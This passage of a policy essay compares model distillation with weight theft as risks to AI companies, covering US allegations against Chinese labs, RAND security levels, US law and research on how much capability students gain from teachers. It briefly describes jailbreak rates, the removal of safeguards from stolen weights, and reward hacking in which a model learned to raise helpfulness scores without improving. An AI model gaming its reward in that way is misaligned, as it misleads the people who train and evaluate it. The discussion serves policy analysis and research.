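| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) or R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 |
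| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

Later versions could explain the list if the agencies used "R1 and V3" to mean two model families. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025. The agencies may also have listed every model that DeepSeek queried without checking which student each had helped to train. MiniMax's entry has a similar problem, since it lists Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. An update to M2 that December could have used Gemini 3 Pro.

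The errors don't rule out distillation by DeepSeek. OpenAI privately raised concerns soon after R1's release, and GPT-4o was available early enough to have been distilled. But no Claude, Gemini or Grok model on DeepSeek's list can explain the original R1, whose success first drew wide attention to the company. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so the missing cost could only be for data from models available by the end of 2024.

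The agencies make a more recent claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The timing makes this possible, because Fable 5 was already on sale when Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026 and compared the two models, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

But Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the claim. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is the one Zhipu gave up. It also says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed in its ten-day operation went to Opus models. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says Moonshot clearly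 distilled Claude, probably mostly Fable, but that this is "nothing close to the whole story". K3 is also a very large model, and its preliminary score on a combined index of AI capabilities was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, though some earlier models on that trend may also have benefited from distillation.

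## The view that stolen weights remain the greater loss

People who think theft of the weights is still the greater danger start from the point that distilled models fall short of the original. Even the White House, which wants to stop unauthorized distillation, concedes this. A distiller has to wait for a model's release, collect its answers and train on them, and ends up with a partial copy, while someone who steals the weights has the whole model at once.

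### What a thief gets

The best-known study of this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organization. It explains that a rival needs chips, data and research to reproduce a model, and it cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (how its layers fit together), which the structure of the file might reveal. RAND estimated the running cost at less than $5 per million tokens.

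A thief can also do everything a distiller does, with fewer restrictions. The thief can ask the stolen model any number of questions and see its full reasoning and the probability of every token, and no provider can cut off access. The thief can use these outputs to train other models, or continue training the stolen one.

Having the weights also makes safeguards easier to remove. In DeepSeek's jailbreak tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its reasoning model R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with a separate filtering system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter, and DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning could undo the safety training in the model itself. Distillation can also produce a model without safeguards, but a stolen model has all the original's abilities.

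A thief can also study the model's internals. According to RAND, some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights. A thief could use the same methods to look for weaknesses in the version the company still sells. Queries reveal much less about the internals. The attack by Carlini and colleagues, for example, recovered only the last layer.

Finally, outsiders cannot query a model that a company keeps internal, but a thief with access to the right servers could steal its weights. Interconnects mentions that leading developers have such models for generating training data.

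There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral. But RAND also says that most operations by advanced hacking groups go undiscovered for years, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that none took place.

### Five levels of security

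RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods that attackers could use to get a model's weights, from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures | Measures against extraction through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
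| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, two-step login | None specific |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests | None specific |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that stops even authorized staff from copying the file | Blocking suspicious queries, limiting use per account |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Small random changes to outputs |
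| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Fully isolated networks, or special hardware that can't release the weights | Response times that don't depend on the weights |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to the newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

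AI companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that's right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most leading models.

RAND's 38 methods include two that need only queries to the model. One is distillation, and the other is model extraction, an attempt to work out the weights themselves. The experts' opinions of extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

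But RAND offers less against queries than against intruders. It considers the measures in the last column less reliable than most of the others. The limit on use per account also does little against distillation. RAND reasons that someone restricted to 100 tokens a second would probably need months to extract all the weights, but distillers use many accounts at once. If the roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February had all run at that speed, they could have collected about 207 billion tokens a day. Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected only 150 to 400 billion tokens over the entire campaigns Anthropic described. RAND's advice to look for unusual patterns across all users would be more useful against such a network.

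### Learning from one's own attempts

Interconnects gives a technical reason to think distillation transfers less than these numbers suggest. A teacher's answers can give a student a good start, but the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's method shows what this involves. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for using the required format, makes no difference to the idea.) Each attempt then gets a score:

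$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the 16 rewards differ. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question. A teacher's examples help here because they can take a student from almost never solving a type of problem to solving it occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then build on those successes.

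A company can also get those first successes by paying experts to write worked solutions, or by having its own model try each problem many times and training it on the few attempts that succeed. Both methods are slower or more expensive than copying a stronger model.

After that, the student has to learn from its own attempts, so the rival needs chips to generate them, a wide range of tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Interconnects therefore argues that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation.

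Interconnects thinks data from Claude could meaningfully improve Moonshot's and MiniMax's models. Supervised fine-tuning for Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax may have collected that much from Claude. But Interconnects doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the later stages of Chinese developers' training, and doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect in months gained.

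### R1-Zero

DeepSeek also tested whether a model needs example solutions at all. It took V3-Base, a version of its V3 model that had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning directly. The model, named R1-Zero, made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

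R1-Zero also began to write longer solutions and check and correct its own work, although nobody had shown it examples of this. The training took about 101,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000, not counting the much larger job of training V3-Base.

OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking hidden reasoning from its models. R1-Zero is good evidence that DeepSeek could have reached a similar level in mathematics without that reasoning. DeepSeek published R1-Zero, so outsiders can test its abilities, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's account of how it was trained.

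DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add answers written by OpenAI's models. But some of the pages contained many such answers, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly.

DeepSeek cites an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before o1, to rule out any influence from o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning works only on models trained on o1's reasoning. But answers from earlier models may still have helped, and the score is far below R1-Zero's.

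R1-Zero was also much better at mathematics than at being a useful assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its text was hard to read. On one test of general helpfulness it scored 24.7%, compared with 87.6% for R1, which had more varied training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that skipping the examples makes training unstable and leads to mixed languages and repetitive loops. R1-Zero had some of these problems, but its scores show that a model can improve greatly despite them.

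For R1, DeepSeek added a first stage of training on a few thousand examples. It produced them mainly by selecting correct solutions from R1-Zero and having V3 and human annotators rewrite them. So even when DeepSeek wanted examples to start from, it could make them with its own models.

Absolute Zero, a later system described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), goes further by having a model invent its own tasks, check its answers by running code and train on the results. It reached the best performance of its time in mathematics and programming without outside examples.

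These successes all involve answers that a program can check. DeepSeek says that extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, is still an open problem. Software engineering has tests, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 was only modestly better than V3 at those tasks. Since agentic coding is one of the distillers' main targets, R1-Zero is weaker evidence about what they could do there without a teacher model.

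### How a teacher can help with reinforcement learning

The obvious reply to Interconnects is that a teacher model can also grade attempts and write tasks. Anthropic says Chinese companies used Claude in these ways.

DeepSeek's paper shows that this sort of help is useful. To train R1 on programming, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites. The official tests weren't public, so DeepSeek had V2.5, an older model of its own, write programs that generated new tests, and kept the tests that distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. It also used V3 to compare some of R1's answers with reference answers and to judge which of two replies was more helpful.

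A better judge would probably have helped more. When DeepSeek trained against a model that scored helpfulness, the scores could keep rising while performance on programming contests fell, because the student had learned to raise its scores without improving. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. A stronger teacher's scores might be harder to inflate, which would make it most useful for tasks that a program can't check. But DeepSeek did all this with its own models, so a rival that loses access to Claude can still use its own.

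Training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it more than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with its larger models. DeepSeek had full access to those models' reasoning, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

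The rival's own compute and engineering matter, but a teacher model can reduce how much of both it needs. R1-Zero also makes theft look less valuable to a company as capable as DeepSeek, because a company that can soon build a similar model by itself saves less time by stealing one.

### How many months locked weights protect

A simple model makes it easier to compare these cases. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate from any study. Suppose a company has just finished training a model, and a thief could start using a stolen file immediately. Let $I$ be the number of months a rival would need to match the model independently, $R$ the delay before the company releases it, and $D$ the time the rival then needs to distil it. If the weights are secure, the rival will take whichever route is faster, so locking them protects

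$$V = \min(I,\ R + D)$$

months of lead.

| Situation | $I$ | $R$ | $D$ | Months protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release after two months | 12 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Release after four months | 12 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No release | 12 | – | – | 12 |
| Distillation too slow to matter | 12 | 2 | 15 | 12 |
| A rival that is close behind | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, distillation reduces the value of securing the weights from 12 months to 7. That is a serious loss, but 7 months is still more than half the lead. If the company never releases the model, there is nothing to distil, and securing the weights protects all 12 months.

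Stopping distillation would recover the other 5 months only if the weights are secure, since blocking distillers protects nothing once a thief has the file. This is a good reason to secure the weights first, even for a company that loses more to distillation in practice.

The model assumes that the student matches the teacher after five months, but the student may match it in coding and remain behind elsewhere. If the student never catches up in some ability, distillation doesn't shorten the lead in that ability. The model also treats distillation and independent research as separate routes, although a rival can use a teacher's answers to speed up its own research, which would shorten $I$.

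The model also leaves out the chance of theft. Weights can be stolen despite good security, and nobody may try to steal them even if security is poor. If better security reduces the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, the expected gain in the first case is 0.3 × 7, or about two months. A thief may also need time to set up servers for a very large model. If that takes a month, securing the weights protects 6 months instead of 7.

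The biggest omission is that attackers differ in what they can do. A criminal group that can't train a large model can't develop an equivalent itself and has no practical way to distil one, so secure weights could keep that capability from it indefinitely, unless someone else publishes an equally good model.

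## The view that learning from outputs is not a security matter

China's government denies that distillation is a security problem, and some American researchers and lawyers think the danger is at least exaggerated. People who disagree about whether theft or distillation harms an AI company more usually agree that both are security problems.

Three US agencies accused six Chinese companies on 8 September 2026. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly. It promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies, but didn't answer any of the allegations about particular companies. The foreign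 ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and, as The Next Web points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026), didn't answer those allegations either.

The ministry had made a similar statement in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, notes in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second does not support the first.

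*America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that American companies want government protection because they spend billions of dollars on training, and that investment loses value if a rival can get similar abilities cheaply. This motive is plausible, but a company can have it and still be telling the truth.

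Nathan Lambert makes a narrower argument in the May 2026 Interconnects essay *The distillation panic*. Lambert wants American companies to stop outsiders from extracting hidden reasoning, and thinks this matters for the American lead. But Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it may lead policymakers to treat a standard research method as a crime, and would call the misconduct jailbreaking or abuse instead.

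Lambert also shows that a distilled model would be hard to define. Suppose a developer uses GPT to write examples for training a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The developer then runs a huge number of documents through the small model and trains a third model on the results. It isn't clear whether that third model counts as distilled from GPT. Lambert has a stake in the answer, having helped build the open Olmo models, which learned from a mix of open and closed models.

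These critics often conflate the claims that training on another model's answers is lawful, that it is fair, and that it is harmless, although the evidence for each is different.

### What US law covers

Lawyers who have studied distillation distinguish how a company gets a model's answers from what it does with them. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that training on the answers isn't theft under copyright, patent or trade-secret law, but that using false accounts to collect them may be illegal. *License to Distill*, by Variant, an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the leading AI companies, reaches much the same conclusion. The table applies this reasoning to three kinds of distiller. Its entries are predictions, because there is no clear precedent.

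| Area of law | Customer with a valid account | Banned company using false accounts | Company that buys saved conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably no claim | Probably no claim | Probably no claim |
| Contract | Breach, but a court may not enforce the ban on training | Stronger claim, based on the rules about accounts | Probably no claim against the buyer |
| Trade secrets | Weak claim | Arguable but untested | Weak claim |
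| Computer access | Probably no claim | Good claim, if the provider can prove enough loss | Probably no claim against the buyer |

Copyright is a poor fit because, according to the Congressional Research Service, US courts have not recognized it in works without a human author. Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in Claude's answers.

The most helpful case for AI companies is probably Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, trained a legal research tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which summarize points of law in court decisions. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* recounts that Westlaw's owner had refused ROSS a licence, so ROSS got the material through another company. ROSS lost, and lost again on appeal in September 2026. But people wrote those headnotes, so there was a copyright to infringe. The appeals court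 also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

AI companies rely mainly on their terms of use, which ban training competing models. Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that they knew of no AI company that had gone to court to enforce its terms. A contract also binds only the people who agree to it, and someone who trains on model answers that a user posted online or a data vendor sold may never have agreed to the terms.

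A court may also refuse to enforce the ban on training. Federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to create a private form of copyright, and in 2024 a judge used this reasoning against the social network X, which had sued Bright Data for collecting public posts. X didn't own the posts, but its terms would have let it control copying as if it did. AI companies that give away the rights to their models' answers have a similar problem, though their position is somewhat better because their business customers pay for access under a contract. Rules against false account details and unapproved resale are even less open to this challenge, since they concern conduct rather than copying.

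Anthropic argued the other side of this question when Reddit sued it for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic replied that copyright law overrode Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed, though only for the purpose of deciding which court should hear the case. Anthropic has since repeated the argument in state court, and distillers could use it against Anthropic.

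Trade-secret law protects information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. It also lets people study a product they acquired fairly, and defenders of distillation say that paying customers are doing this. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing argument that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner sells access to but does not release. No court has accepted this argument. It is hard to call ordinary answers secret when anyone with an account can get them.

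The volume of outputs collected might matter. In Compulife v. Newman, an appeals court held that using bots to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public database could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj thinks this ruling doesn't extend to distillation, because it concerned a company's own database and alleged copying of its code.

Sokhansanj accepted in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they could. That premise looks weaker since September, when Anthropic reported that Moonshot had built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges. If the system recovered what Claude actually wrote, Anthropic has a much better trade-secret claim, because it withholds that text from customers.

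The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, concerns access, and the Supreme Court decided in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that people don't break it merely by misusing information they are allowed to see. This probably protects a customer who trains a model on answers from a valid account. A company that returns under false names after a ban is at greater legal risk, and courts have accepted in scraping cases that such a return can be unauthorized access. To win damages, the provider must also show at least $5,000 of loss, and courts disagree about whether the cost of investigating the intrusion counts.

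The Chinese ministry therefore has a reasonable legal argument about training on answers, but not about the way Chinese companies allegedly obtained them. Opening accounts under a false identity or paying with stolen card details is wrong whatever the answers are for. The ministry's closest reply is that some American companies impose unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions. But in *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, Xu (2026) defends Anthropic's right to turn customers away, as a restaurant may, despite doubting that blocking distillation would keep China behind.

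Even a strong legal claim may be worth little in practice because, as Variant points out, the companies most willing to use false accounts are often in countries that won't enforce an American judgment.

### Fairness

The companies that complain about distillation trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating their books, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. In October, the judge in a separate suit by music publishers called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery", as Law360 reports in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Sokhansanj objects to letting AI companies learn from everyone else while giving them new rights to stop others learning from their models.

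This is a strong argument against giving AI companies ownership of their models' answers, but a weaker defence of the distillers, who also pay the original authors nothing. Variant notes that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace the books it learned from in the same way. That difference could matter in court, though authors who fear losing readers to AI may not find it persuasive.

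The copyright suit that book authors brought against Anthropic suggests a standard that would treat AI developers and distillers alike. The judge ruled that training on the books was fair use but let the claims about pirated copies proceed, and Anthropic settled those claims. By the same standard, a distiller may train on answers it obtained honestly but has no right to obtain answers by deception.

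The charge of double standards is harder to assess, because some of the examples are not comparable. Fudan University cites Cursor, an American coding company that built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor was slow to admit this, but Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, and Cursor started from the model's weights rather than from collected outputs. Nvidia's Nemotron models are a better example of distillation, since Lambert says they learned largely from the outputs of Chinese models, but those Chinese models were also open.

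Elon Musk's xAI is a more awkward case for Washington. At a trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, and he answered "Partly." OpenAI's models are closed, and its terms forbid training competitors on their outputs. Yet the US agencies named only Chinese companies as distillers and listed xAI's Grok among the victims, as eSecurity Planet reports in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate and object to false accounts, proxies and evasion. It is unclear whether xAI used any of these methods. If it used only ordinary accounts, the agencies can consistently treat it differently from the Chinese companies, though it may still have broken its contract with OpenAI.

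### Harm

Lambert and Sokhansanj both support action against abuse of the serving interface, but they doubt that distillation explains as much of China's progress as officials think.

Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a teacher's examples matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning. Contrary to the US agencies, Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3. The best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. If open models can serve as teachers, cutting off access to Claude will not stop distillation.

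Xu visited most of China's leading AI developers, including the three that Anthropic accused in February, and thinks distillation is mainly a way to get data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to produce and check training data. One team told Xu's group that it had tried Chinese vendors and found their work poor. Independent developers such as Moonshot and MiniMax therefore turn to distillation, whereas those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Xu expects a Chinese data industry to grow if demand exists, so losing access to American models would set some developers back only temporarily.

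Anthropic's September report doesn't fit this account well. Alibaba had by far the highest count, though Xu had put it among the companies that need distillation less, and the report also named Xiaomi. Xu had allowed that such companies might distil as well, but if Anthropic's attributions are right, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Alibaba may have found that data from its own businesses couldn't replace the reasoning of a stronger model.

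The Commerce Ministry's defence also makes it harder to argue that distillation has little effect. The ministry praises the technique for helping models learn efficiently and for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. A method that can spread useful abilities in this way may also spread dangerous ones.

Whether a company obtained outputs legally doesn't settle whether learning from them is a security matter. Suppose an American startup opens an account in its own name, pays for answers about software vulnerabilities, trains a model on them and publishes the weights. The provider might have a claim for breach of contract, but criminals could use the published model just as easily as if the startup had lied about who it was. A company that used false accounts to copy Claude's prose style would be acting dishonestly but creating little danger. Lambert's distinction between distillation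 and abuse of access is useful for deciding whom to punish, but a government worried about hacking or biological weapons also has to consider what the trained model can do.

Countermeasures can also do harm. Lambert fears that vague rules could make it too risky for Americans to use Chinese open models, which many academics and small companies depend on. He estimates that replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. The Center for Data Innovation, which favours a legal framework against large-scale extraction, warns that a careless law could criminalize ordinary academic testing of models.

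Sokhansanj proposes that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measure the danger before Congress adopts stronger restrictions. The center could test whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open models already offer the same help. If open models do, blocking distillers would protect little, but if they don't, a customer's payment for the answers is no reason to ignore the risk.

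## How much capability passes through outputs

Sokhansanj's proposed tests would extend a common kind of experiment, in which researchers test a student model, train it on a teacher model's answers and test it again. Most of these experiments concern mathematics, programming and computer tasks. In some, the student nearly matched its teacher, and in others it got worse.

The share of the gap that the student closes makes the results easier to compare:

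$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

If a student scores 20% before training and 50% after, and the teacher scores 80%, the student has closed half the gap. A student that closes 100% of the gap matches the teacher on that test, though it may still be far behind on others.

### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small open models could match ChatGPT after training on its answers, as many developers then hoped. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion weights and trained on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Hired raters judged their answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on standard tests the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that were common in their training data. They had learned ChatGPT's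 style without its accuracy, and the raters often didn't notice that the answers were less accurate.

How much a model gained from imitating ChatGPT depended heavily on the prompts. In a 2023 test, a model with 13 billion weights answered 20% of a set of factual questions correctly before training on ChatGPT's outputs, and ChatGPT answered 31%. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations lowered the model's score to 15%. Training on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test raised it to 27%, which closed nearly two thirds of the gap. Imitation could already copy one narrow skill, but not ChatGPT as a whole. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", which reported these results, argues that better base models would help more than further imitation.

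### Reasoning from a thousand examples

By 2025 the base models were much better. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. They chose 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose interface still showed its reasoning.

Before training, the student solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the competition that DeepSeek used to test R1-Zero. After 26 minutes of training on 16 chips, it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. The teacher solved 18. Training on all 59,000 examples the researchers had collected produced a student that solved 16, about the same as with the 1,000 selected ones, while training on 1,000 random examples produced one that solved only 11.

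A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics. The researchers suggest that the student already had most of the ability from its earlier training, and that the examples taught it to use that ability by reasoning at length. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites related work in which students learned even from demonstrations with factual errors, which also suggests that the structure of the reasoning matters a lot. If so, a rival who trains on the outputs is partly copying a way of reasoning, and needs a good base model to benefit from it.

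DeepSeek's experiments with R1 show how much the student model matters. DeepSeek trained several models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, including the 32-billion-weight Qwen student that did better when trained on those examples than with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-weight student | 28.9% | 16.9% | 33.8% |
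| 7-billion-weight student | 55.5% | 37.6% | 49.1% |
| 14-billion-weight student | 69.7% | 53.1% | 59.1% |
| 32-billion-weight student | 72.6% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 71.5% |

The largest of these students came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests, although R1 has about 20 times as many weights. An outsider who copies a closed model without the access DeepSeek had to the teacher's reasoning will usually get less of its capability.

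### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, looked for a general rule in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained many teachers and students of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. With the details of one factor left out, it is

$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

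$L_S$ is the student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N$ is the number of weights in the student and $D$ the number of tokens it trains on. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants estimated from the experiments. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would reach by training on ordinary text without a teacher. The factor $g$ grows as the teacher gets better, especially once the teacher's loss falls below $\tilde{L}_S$.

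The term after the plus sign, $g$, is the student's failure to imitate its teacher. A bigger student or more data reduces it. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but increases $g$, so the student's total loss can rise or fall. In a made-up example, a teacher with a loss of 2.4 and a gap of 0.1 gives the student a loss of 2.5. A better teacher with a loss of 2.2 might leave the same student with a gap of 0.4, for a loss of 2.6. With a weaker student, the total starts rising at a lower level of teacher capability.

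The Apple researchers also found that a student with enough data and computing power does at least as well without a teacher. Distillation therefore mainly saves on training, which fits the argument that it helps companies short of chips. But the students in their experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so their constants don't apply to a company that collects Claude's answers.

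Later work has found the same general pattern. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that giving a teacher more weights or more training can make the student worse in pretraining, and that a weak teacher can sometimes improve a stronger student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found much the same for students trained on written reasoning. Models with 671 billion and 235 billion weights were often worse teachers than the much smaller QwQ-32B. Reasoning from an unfamiliar model family also tended to work less well. But weak teachers could fail too, and neither size nor family reliably predicted the best match.

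The length of a teacher's reasoning may partly explain how well its student performs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The student scored 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the brief one. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), Kimi K3 was the strongest teacher, scoring 27.0, but its student scored only 19.7, while the best student of another teacher scored 22.8. K3's student had learned K3's fairly short reasoning but not its accuracy.

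### Agents

The experiments closest to the recorded campaigns concern agents. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, into computer tasks that a program can check. They took about 8,100 tasks that all four teacher models had solved and trained two Qwen student models on each teacher's record of commands and results. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 harder computer tasks. Before training, the student with 8 billion weights scored 2.5% and the one with 32 billion scored 3.4%.

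| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion-weight student | 32-billion-weight student | Share of gap closed by the larger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 48% |

The models' ranking as teachers was almost the reverse of their ranking at the tasks. Claude was by far the best at the tasks and the worst teacher, though its students still improved. Yang and colleagues attribute this to DeepSeek's model often looking at the relevant files before changing anything, which Claude rarely did. Claude can apparently manage without these checks, but a weaker model that learns to skip them makes mistakes. A 32-billion-weight student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts did better than one trained on Claude's 8,100 successful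 attempts.

This gives Anthropic little protection, because a distiller can ask the model to work differently. When the researchers told Claude to inspect the files first, the larger student's score rose to 19.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the tasks, reference solutions and tests, so even the students taught by DeepSeek's model depended on Claude.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, got a similar result with other teachers. They trained a separate copy of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 examples from each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at the tests but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, compared with 18.2% for the student of GLM-4.7, an older open model. Even GPT-5.3-Codex's examples raised the Qwen model's average well above the 2.7% it scored without this training.

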